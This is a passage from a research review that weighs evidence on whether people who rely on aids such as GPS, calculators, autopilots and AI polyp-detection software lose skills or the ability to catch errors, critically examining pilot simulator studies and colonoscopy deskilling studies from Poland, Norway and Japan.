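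*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate overall effect. It mixed tests of memory with measures of brain activity and of how clever people feel after searching online, so it is a weaker summary of this evidence than a meta-analysis would normally be. The individual effects range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, which suggests that the studies were not measuring the same thing. For the group of studies labeled "cognitive measurement," the range of plausible averages includes zero.

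One of the meta-analysis's main conclusions, that North Americans are more susceptible to the Google effect, also conflicts with its own results. On its scale, a higher number means a stronger effect, but the figure for North America is negative relative to the comparison region. The meta-analysis is therefore weak support for any claim about memory, and the individual recall experiments are more informative.

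Those experiments concern information that people never memorized or forgot within minutes. They don't show that anyone became worse at memorizing, and participants remembered more when they had reason to distrust the computer. Wegner told Harvard Magazine that nobody knew what effects depending on computers would have. But facts that a supervisor hasn't memorized can still matter. A pharmacist who looks up every dose and remembers none has nothing to compare a wrong dose with unless she looks up the correct one again.

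### Finding the way with GPS

Navigation is closer to the skills that supervisors might lose, because finding a route takes practice and people apply that skill in places they have never been. Short experiments again show that people remember less when a device guides them. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk through unfamiliar streets with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after a guide had shown them the route. The GPS users drew less accurate maps afterwards than the people who had followed the guide. That could happen to anyone who looks at a screen instead of the street, however good their sense of direction.

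Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked whether years of GPS use affect spatial memory more generally. They estimated 50 regular drivers' lifetime GPS use, then tested the drivers in virtual environments without GPS. Those with more GPS experience did worse on tests of how well they remembered landmarks, formed a mental map and used spatial relationships to find their way.

This part of the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether GPS use had weakened the drivers' spatial memory or whether people with poor spatial memory had bought GPS devices. Dahmani and Bohbot found that the heavier users didn't report a poorer sense of direction, and they took this as evidence that GPS use caused the difference. But people can misjudge their sense of direction, and some may rely on GPS because they dislike planning routes and have never practiced it. GPS would have had little to do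 with those drivers' failure to acquire the skill.

The longitudinal part of the study is better suited to detecting a lost skill. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Testing the deskilling claim requires this kind of evidence, but there is very little of it. With 13 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a study this small can detect only a strong relationship and is likely to exaggerate any it finds. The drivers also chose how much to use GPS, so someone whose spatial memory was already declining for another reason might have used it more because of that decline.

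A more convincing study would randomly assign experienced navigators to use or avoid GPS for a year or more, and test them without it before and after. Until someone does this, it is plausible but not established that GPS erodes navigation skill.

### Calculators in the classroom

Schools offer better evidence about learning, because researchers can give calculators to some classes and compare them with others. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 reports on calculators in schools. In most grades, students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching did at least as well with pencil and paper as students who didn't use them, and average students often did better. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

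A possible explanation is that fourth graders are still learning to multiply and divide larger numbers by hand, so the calculator takes over work they need to practice, while older students already know how to do it. But one bad result among a dozen grades could also be due to chance, and the pattern would be more convincing if later research had found it in children at the same stage of learning.

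Ellington (2003) combined 54 later studies and found that students' calculation and problem-solving scores improved when they could use calculators both in lessons and in the test. When the test didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed, although calculator use didn't hold back students' skills overall. Hembree and Dessart had also found much higher scores when students could use calculators in the test.

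A test taken with calculators measures how well a student and a calculator work together. Scores can improve greatly even if the student has learned nothing new, because the calculator does the arithmetic. Only a test without calculators measures unaided performance. Similarly, studies of AI assistance that test people only while the AI is available can't show how well they perform without it.

These results suggest that calculators don't keep students from learning arithmetic, at least where teachers continue to teach it. They don't show what would happen if a school stopped teaching it. Because the studies followed students who were still learning, they also don't show whether an adult who learned long division at school loses the skill after 30 years of using a calculator.

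### Phones and attention

A phone might reduce unaided performance even when people aren't using it. Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) asked students to silence their phones and leave them on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room while they took tests of working memory and reasoning. Students did best with their phones in another room and worst with them on the desk. Ward and colleagues proposed that resisting the phone uses up some of people's attention, even when they aren't aware of thinking about it.

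Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022) repeated one of the experiments and didn't find the effect. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023) pooled the available studies and found a small average reduction in performance. If the effect exists, it is probably too small to explain many missed errors.

Even a large effect would reflect inattention rather than lost skill, because on Ward's account the students could use more of their abilities once the phone was gone.

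### Whether users notice when an aid is wrong

None of the studies described so far asked people to find an aid's mistakes. People do have to catch some of these mistakes in everyday use, and the table shows how they might do so. The table leaves out the silent phone on a desk because the phone gives no answer to check.

| Aid | A typical error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | A page is false or out of date | The user knows better or finds another source that disagrees |
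| Saved file | An entry is missing or has changed | The user remembers what she saved or has another copy |
| GPS | The route leads to a closed road or the wrong town | The road looks wrong, or the user knows the area |
| Calculator | The user presses a wrong key and gets the right answer to the wrong sum | The user makes a rough estimate that is very different |

Calculators need the least checking because they almost never miscalculate. Users mostly have to catch their own typing mistakes. Search results need more checking, and in this respect search is most like a chatbot. Drivers can often spot a GPS error from what they see around them, such as a closed road, even if they couldn't have planned the route themselves.

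Experimenters can test error detection directly by planting mistakes. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments that altered information people had stored outside their heads. Participants rarely noticed the changes. When the experimenters inserted new information, participants often later remembered it as something they had saved themselves.

In the locked-folder case in the Stone and Storm manuscript, by contrast, students saw an error message when saving failed, and they adjusted by the next list. The people whose records had changed got no such warning. People may therefore quickly stop trusting an aid that visibly breaks down but still accept one that gives wrong information without warning.

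*Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, by Lu, Kelly and Risko, suggests why a planted item can be hard to spot. Participants wrote down lists of words closely related to a missing word, such as "bed," "rest" and "tired" for "sleep." They were more likely to falsely recall the missing word when they expected to have their lists during the test. Someone who offloads a list may remember its general theme but not its exact contents. They could then still notice an unrelated entry, but a wrong entry that fits the theme would look familiar.

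LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) ran a more direct test with calculators. They gave college students an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers to some problems, and looked for students who said they were suspicious, overrode the answer or redid the calculation. Many students accepted wrong answers without doing any of these. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to become suspicious.

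That last result partly supports the lost-skill answer by linking the ability to do a task with the ability to notice errors in it. But people who are good with numbers may also be more careful or more willing to challenge a computer, and the experiment didn't test whether using calculators had made anyone worse with numbers. To test whether calculator use weakens both abilities, researchers would have to assign people to months of work with or without a calculator, measure their unaided arithmetic, and then see whether they notice planted wrong answers. A similar experiment with GPS could send drivers on plausible but wrong routes through a town they used to know well.

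## How unused skills fade, and the evidence from airline pilots

For decades, armed forces have studied how fast trained adults lose a skill, which is hard to tell from research on calculators and GPS. They study it because reservists may train only once or twice a year and still have to do the job when their unit is called up. In a typical experiment, researchers teach people a task, test them, and then test them again after days or months without practice.

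### How fast skills fade without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 of these before-and-after comparisons. On average, people scored 0.95 standard deviations lower on the second test. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who had an average score at the end of training and then dropped one standard deviation would score lower than about 84% of the group had.

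But she would not have lost 84% of the skill. Arthur and colleagues seem to make a similar mistake. They report a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, and write that the average participant was then performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. A loss of that size puts the average person below about 92% of the original scores, but it doesn't show what percentage of the skill remains. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because their detailed results give 1.27 instead of 1.4, based on only three comparisons.

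People generally lost more skill after longer gaps, but the increase was far from steady. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.03 after six months to a year. These figures come from different studies with different tasks, so they don't show how any one skill declines over time.

Tatel and Ackerman (2025) analyzed far more data in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, using 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They looked only at skills with a physical component, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

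*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the doctoral dissertation that preceded the paper, estimates the total loss of accuracy at 0.72 standard deviations after six months without practice and 1.18 after a year. Someone who was average at the end of training would therefore drop to about the 24th percentile after six months and the 12th after a year. These are averages, and results varied widely between studies. Time without practice explained only about 14% of the differences between studies in accuracy and about 5% in speed, so it is not enough to predict how much skill a person has lost.

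How much skill people lose also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical tasks. Some researchers had expected the reverse, because people can rehearse a thinking task in their heads. Arthur and colleagues left out studies that involved mental rehearsal because they counted it as practice. A supervisor who works through each problem along with the machine may be getting some of this practice, so her thinking skills could last longer than those of someone who stops practicing altogether.

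How well people first learned the skill probably matters too. Earlier reviewers thought the best protection against forgetting was overlearning, or continuing to practice a task after getting it right. Arthur and colleagues couldn't test this idea properly because only 30 of the 178 comparisons included any information about overlearning, and the amount of extra practice varied little.

People also seem to do worse when the test differs from the training. Their performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when researchers retested them in the same place with the same procedure, and by 2.07 when something had changed. This was the largest difference in the analysis, but the 2.07 figure comes from only four comparisons. If that figure is right, supervisors may struggle to use an old skill in an emergency that looks nothing like their training.

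These rates don't apply directly to experienced supervisors. About 88% of the comparisons that Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks, and also when people had occasional chances to perform the task. An airline captain has learned her job far more thoroughly than most people in these experiments, and she still spends her working days in a cockpit, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. Multiplying 0.08 by the number of months since she last navigated by hand would probably exaggerate her loss.

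### What pilots could still do without the automation

Pilots are the best-studied group who supervise automation. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the plane was and recognizing abnormal situations.

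*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same split appears in pilots who keep flying but leave much of the work to automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots each spent about five hours in a simulator, split into two sessions. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in planes with a flight management computer, which steers the plane along a route the crew has programmed. Another 747 pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the second seat and carried out routine tasks on request, but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

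The researchers first tested hand-flying by removing the automation in steps. Pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand without it. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but most flew well anyway. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Without the flight director, pilots went off course on only 1 of 48 occasions.

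The pilots had more trouble with speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is one of the busiest parts of a flight. They missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The table in Casner and colleagues' paper gives the higher figure for flying without the flight director, but according to the text, pilots did worse with it. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a summary for the aviation industry, repeats both versions. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. If the table is right, pilots relying on basic instruments coped less well under pressure than that conclusion suggests.

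Navigation went much worse. Pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons on the ground, without the flight management computer or its map. Every pilot had trained extensively in this method, but none still practiced it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how to use it. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next:

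- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud.
- Four didn't set the final approach course printed on the chart, and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they had to decide whether to abandon the landing. Three others announced that point when they were at least three nautical miles from it.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
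- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one of the 16 pilots finished without any of these errors.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then introduced three. In one, the pilot's own altimeter lagged, and in another, his heading indicator was wrong, but other instruments in the cockpit still gave correct readings. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

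| What pilots did (out of 16) | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Casner and colleagues list recognizing instrument failures among the skills that gave pilots trouble, but nearly all of the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and their trouble came afterwards. All five pilots who didn't cross-check the altimeter strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot followed them until the stick shaker, which shakes the controls to warn of a stall, went off. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two of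 these warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

This study shows why it matters to separate error detection from diagnosis and correction. Its results come closer to showing that pilots had not become worse at catching failures, although the abstract alone suggests that they had. But an altitude error of 300 feet set off an alert, and the stick shaker signaled the approaching stall. The paper reports how many pilots spoke up but not how soon, so some may have noticed the fault only after an alarm. The pilots may also have been more alert to failures in the simulator than they would be on an ordinary flight.

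Practice at handling faults didn't seem to help. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practiced at their airline with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three cases. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, leaving pilots unprepared for others.

### What pilots thought about while the automation flew

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something unrelated. In the hand-flying tests, they were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Automation is supposed to free pilots to think ahead about the flight, but they spent some of the freed time thinking about other things.

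Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76), but they didn't fly less accurately by hand. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots keep their skills by following along while the computer navigates, whereas others program the route, stop paying attention and gradually lose the skill. This fits the idea that mental rehearsal counts as practice.

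The correlations could also have other explanations. A pilot whose mind wanders a lot may make mistakes in a test because he isn't paying attention, even if his skills haven't faded. With only 16 people, the estimates are very imprecise, and a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

A bigger problem is that Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. The pilots made more errors, and more basic ones, than airlines would accept from someone who navigated by hand every day, so it is reasonable to suspect that they had once been better. But the experiment can't show how much better they had been, or how much of the decline was due to automation. Most of the pilots had also never flown to the airport used in the simulation, and a real copilot might have caught some of the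 errors.

### Recent practice and precision

However, Gillen (2010) reported in *Diminishing Skills?* that airline pilots' basic instrument flying by hand fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot, the highest grade of pilot certificate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, and so could have missed a smaller loss of precision.

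Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) used a more sensitive measure, examining how airline pilots moved the controls as well as how closely the plane kept to its path. They found that the pattern of control movements was related to how much the pilots had flown very recently. A presentation at the RETRE Conference (2009) describes a similar method, tested with 66 airline pilots, that uses a Fourier transform to separate a record of movements into slow and fast components. The results distinguished a student's handling of the controls from an instructor's.

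This kind of measure helps test Bainbridge's claim that operators who are out of practice make clumsier adjustments. A pilot may hold the correct altitude but work much harder to do it. A researcher who looked only at the altitude would conclude that the pilot had lost no skill, even though he might have little attention to spare if something else went wrong.

The largest of these studies, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, strayed further from the correct path. Fleet predicted precision better than rank did. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues,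 2014), which tested 57 Airbus pilots, also found that the level of practice and training mattered.

In the 2016 study, recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Years of experience apparently don't preserve fine control unless the pilot keeps practicing it. This result supports the lost-skill answer fairly strongly, at least for physical skills, because the pilots were fully trained professionals who had once met the same standard.

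The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots is weaker evidence about automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann attribute the erosion of flying skills to automation in their subtitle, but long-haul pilots also take off and land far less often. A pilot who landed by hand every time could still become imprecise if he landed only a few times a month. The two groups may also differ in age, fatigue and the planes they fly, and nobody assigned them to their fleets at random. To separate the effect of automation from that of landing less often, researchers would need pilots who land equally often but differ in how much of each approach they fly by hand.

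### Whether supervisors need the skills that fade

Less precise hand-flying makes the long-haul pilots worse backups for the autopilot, but not necessarily worse at noticing its errors. Navigation skills are more relevant to checking. When the flight management computer turns onto a new course, airline procedures require the crew to confirm on a chart that the course is right. When it calculates where to begin the descent, they are supposed to make a rough calculation too. For both checks, pilots need to know where the plane is and what should happen next, or they have little to compare the computer's choice with. Most of the pilots in the 747 study had trouble keeping track of these things.

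But Casner and colleagues tested how well pilots navigated with the computer switched off, not whether they would notice if it had a wrong route. In normal flight, pilots have a map on the screen, and seeing that the plane is turning away from its destination may take less skill than finding the way without the map. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that pilots would miss navigation errors, but it doesn't show that they do.

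van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested detection more directly. They asked 20 licensed pilots to fly a simulated twin-engine propeller plane both by hand and on autopilot, and introduced two gradual problems without any warning light or sound. In one, an engine slowly lost power. In the other, ice built up and made the plane pitch upward. The researchers told the pilots that the aim was to evaluate how realistic the simulated plane and events were. The pilots had practiced calling out failures beforehand, though, so they may have expected some.

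Pilots noticed the engine problem after about 20 seconds whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. They noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots didn't notice the ice until the plane began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realizing it.

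Pilots seem to have noticed the problem much earlier when they could feel what the autopilot was doing. The control column moved as the autopilot compensated for the ice. Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on it, two noticed the problem only when the plane stalled, compared with six of the seven who didn't. The same people with the same skills could therefore detect a fault early or late depending on what information reached them, so a missed error isn't always due to lost skill. The experiment wasn't designed to measure skill loss, though, since each pilot flew both ways on the same day.

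It shows another gap between detecting a problem and diagnosing it. Every pilot eventually noticed that something was wrong in the icing scenario, but only six named ice as a plausible cause. Others suspected a jammed control or shifted cargo. The plane was unfamiliar to most of the pilots and lacked some displays that would have helped, so their mistakes may have had little to do with fading knowledge.

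The skill-decay meta-analyses don't establish whether the ability to notice errors fades, because neither focused on it. Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills, such as telling similar things apart by sight. Tatel included only tasks that required a physical action, and excluded tests in which people just had to recognize the right answer.

The closest evidence is Arthur and colleagues' finding that people lost 0.85 standard deviations on recognition tests and 0.96 on recall tests. Recognition held up only slightly better, which weakens the argument that supervisors will still recognize errors in work they can no longer do. But only 19 comparisons used recognition tests, and recognizing something learned in training is different from noticing an unexpected fault in a machine that usually works.

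## Whether doctors detect less without AI after working with it

Doctors record the polyps they find during colonoscopies, so researchers can compare how often the same doctors find polyps without AI before and after they start working with it. Casner and colleagues couldn't measure how much skill their pilots had lost, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier.

### A fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience. The centers introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The software then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors couldn't choose which patients to examine without it.

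The main comparison by Budzyń and colleagues covers only colonoscopies done without AI. In roughly the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

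Doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate before and after working with AI (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Most of the adenomas they no longer found were therefore probably small. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval for the change includes a drop of almost half.

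### Other explanations for the fall

The fall varied widely between centers and between male and female doctors. At the two centers with the highest initial detection rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, the rate fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. At the other two, which started at about 22%, the paper's counts imply drops of 0.8 and 3.8 points. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance.

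Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have contributed, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period. That could explain why detection rates fell most at the best centers. It explains the overall fall less convincingly, because the four centers weren't chosen for having high detection rates that autumn. Only four doctors found adenomas more often after the software arrived, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one or two people.

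The patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more people from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the odds ratio (0.70 before adjustment). But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could have missed other differences. Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and doctors find less when they hurry.

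The results with AI make the fall harder to interpret. When doctors used AI, they found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, which is lower than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become so much less thorough that the AI couldn't make up for it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors didn't cause all of the fall on days without AI. A comparison group of doctors who worked during the same months but never used AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

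If the doctors did get worse, clinical trials may exaggerate how much AI helps. A trial that compared AI with no AI over the same months would show detection rising from 22.4% to 25.3% with the software used in Poland. But the doctors' detection rate was higher than both figures before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a decline could account for part of the benefit reported in many randomized trials.

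### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if working with AI caused the whole fall in detection, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. After the doctors started using the software, they still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it. Someone with decades of experience and that much practice without AI should not forget how to spot a polyp within three months.

Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but they favor the explanation that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which is closer to inattention than to lost skill. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark a possible polyp with a green square might search less widely even when she knows the AI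 is off. If so, switching off the AI doesn't immediately restore her attention, and a poor result without AI is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first seems.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, offer a more favorable interpretation. They call the change "skill reallocation." When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. This becomes unsafe, they argue, only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, for example by scheduling practice without it.

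The Polish study didn't measure how doctors spent their effort, so it can't confirm that they reallocated it. The 25.3% detection rate with AI also fits poorly with this interpretation, because if doctors had shifted their effort to more useful work while the software looked for polyps, they should have found at least as many patients with adenomas as before.

Press coverage has sometimes gone further than the researchers. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presented the Polish study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, although Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told the magazine that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Budzyń and Romańczyk, quoted in The Hospitalist, said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior." But in their published reply to the letters, written with Mori, they called the study hypothesis-generating and said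 that better clinical studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

### No clear change in Norway

Mori also helped write the Norwegian study, so the different results don't come from opposing groups of researchers. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

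The clinics measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI (304 of 1,075), 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after AI was removed (284 of 1,045). The odds ratio comparing after with before was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the six doctors got worse and three got better.

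Among the less experienced doctors, detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. The final rate was higher than the first mostly because of which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase, while two others, who already had above-average detection rates, did more than half of the total. After Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), or essentially no change.

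A finding of no change is harder to interpret for doctors who are still learning, because they normally improve with practice. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, and they might have improved more in that time if they had trained without AI.

### How far apart the two results are

The Polish result is statistically significant and the Norwegian one isn't, but that doesn't show that the two results differ. The table compares the experienced doctors in both studies.

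| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| AI during the later measurement | Still in use on other days | Withdrawn |
| Timing | About three months before and three months after AI arrived | Later phase about ten months after the first, on average |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size, or cancer | At least one polyp the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
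| Detection without AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89), adjusted | 0.93 (0.76–1.12), unadjusted |

An approximate check is to take the natural logarithm (ln) of each odds ratio and divide the gap between them by its standard error. The widths of the confidence intervals give standard errors of about 0.13 for Poland and 0.10 for Norway:

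z = (ln 0.93 − ln 0.69) / √(0.13² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.30 / 0.165 ≈ 1.8

The unadjusted Polish odds ratio of 0.70 also gives a z of about 1.8, below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance. Any odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.89 would fit inside both confidence intervals. In Norway, that would mean a fall from 28.3% to between 23% and 26%. The Norwegian results are therefore compatible with a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, but also with no loss.

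The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because each analysis lets starting detection rates vary between doctors but estimates a single average change. If AI affects some doctors more than others, samples of 19 and six are too small to show how it affects doctors in general. One experienced Norwegian doctor's detection rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The rate for the other five fell from 29.6% to 27.2%, which is still well within chance but looks less stable than the result for all six.

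If the results do differ, one plausible reason is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues emphasize this difference and suggest that AI may weaken unaided detection in a way that wears off after doctors stop using it. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than a lost skill. But doctors who had lost some skill could also have regained it by practicing during the last phase, which would hide a loss that lasted only a few weeks.

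The two studies also counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so they would not have noticed if doctors had started missing more of them. The Polish doctors found fewer patients with adenomas but about as many advanced adenomas. Working with AI may therefore make doctors overlook very small growths but have little effect on whether they find larger ones. The Norwegian measure also depends on doctors' estimates of size, so judging a 4 mm polyp to be 5 mm raises a doctor's score.

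Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors kept their skills because they relied little on the AI and continued to search for polyps themselves. They found slightly fewer polyps with it than without it. Some doctors found its sound disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software.

The mix of patients also changed between the phases in Norway. Among those seen by experienced doctors, the share who came because of symptoms rose from 61% to 68%, while the share returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11% to 8%. Doctors find polyps far more often in patients returning for checks, so this shift would have lowered the detection rate even if the doctors' ability had stayed the same.

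### Three years of part-time use in Japan

A larger Japanese study helps test the idea that unaided detection suffers only while doctors are still using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a single center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center put AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. As in Poland, the same doctors kept working both with and without AI. There were 53 of them, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

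Okumura and colleagues matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with cumulative summation, which plots a running total of successes and failures so that a lasting change in performance bends the line. Detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

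If using AI on some patients reliably made doctors less thorough with the rest, the Japanese study should have shown some sign of it. It didn't, which counts against explaining the fall in detection in Poland only by AI still being in use. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. The Japanese study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, and it excluded colonoscopies done by novices.

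*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI doesn't deskill doctors. It acknowledges that the study covered only one center and that some of the study's authors developed the AI system. It wrongly reports that detection in the Polish study fell most among less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

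Doctors in the Japanese study found more of the most serious growths without AI than with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. Okumura's group disagrees in *Reply to Henry and East*. It argues that AI would have made little difference to whether doctors saw the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not account for.

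The reply reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which are 1.3% and 0.7% of the matched groups. But it gives the first percentage as 1.8%, so the difference may be smaller than the published percentages suggest. If the matching left the patients so different, the comparison of adenoma detection is also less reassuring. And if Henry and East are right, a doctor could maintain a good adenoma detection rate while missing more of the findings that matter.

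### Trainees and other specialties

A few studies look at doctors who learned with AI from the beginning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors, some trained with AI and some conventionally. It reported better quality among those trained with AI, the opposite of what we would expect if learning with AI kept doctors from acquiring skill. But with only six doctors, the difference might come from who happened to be in each group.

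Outside colonoscopy, the evidence is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews studies of AI and diagnosis in any specialty, drawing on a search of four medical databases in July and August 2026. Its main conclusions rest on nine studies, and only the Polish one measured what doctors could do without AI after working with it. The review calls the fall in detection in that study a "signal," its term for a result from a single study or from a design with other possible explanations. A single author chose the nine studies without trying to be exhaustive. The nine don't include the Norwegian and Japanese studies, and relevant work in radiology or pathology could be missing too.

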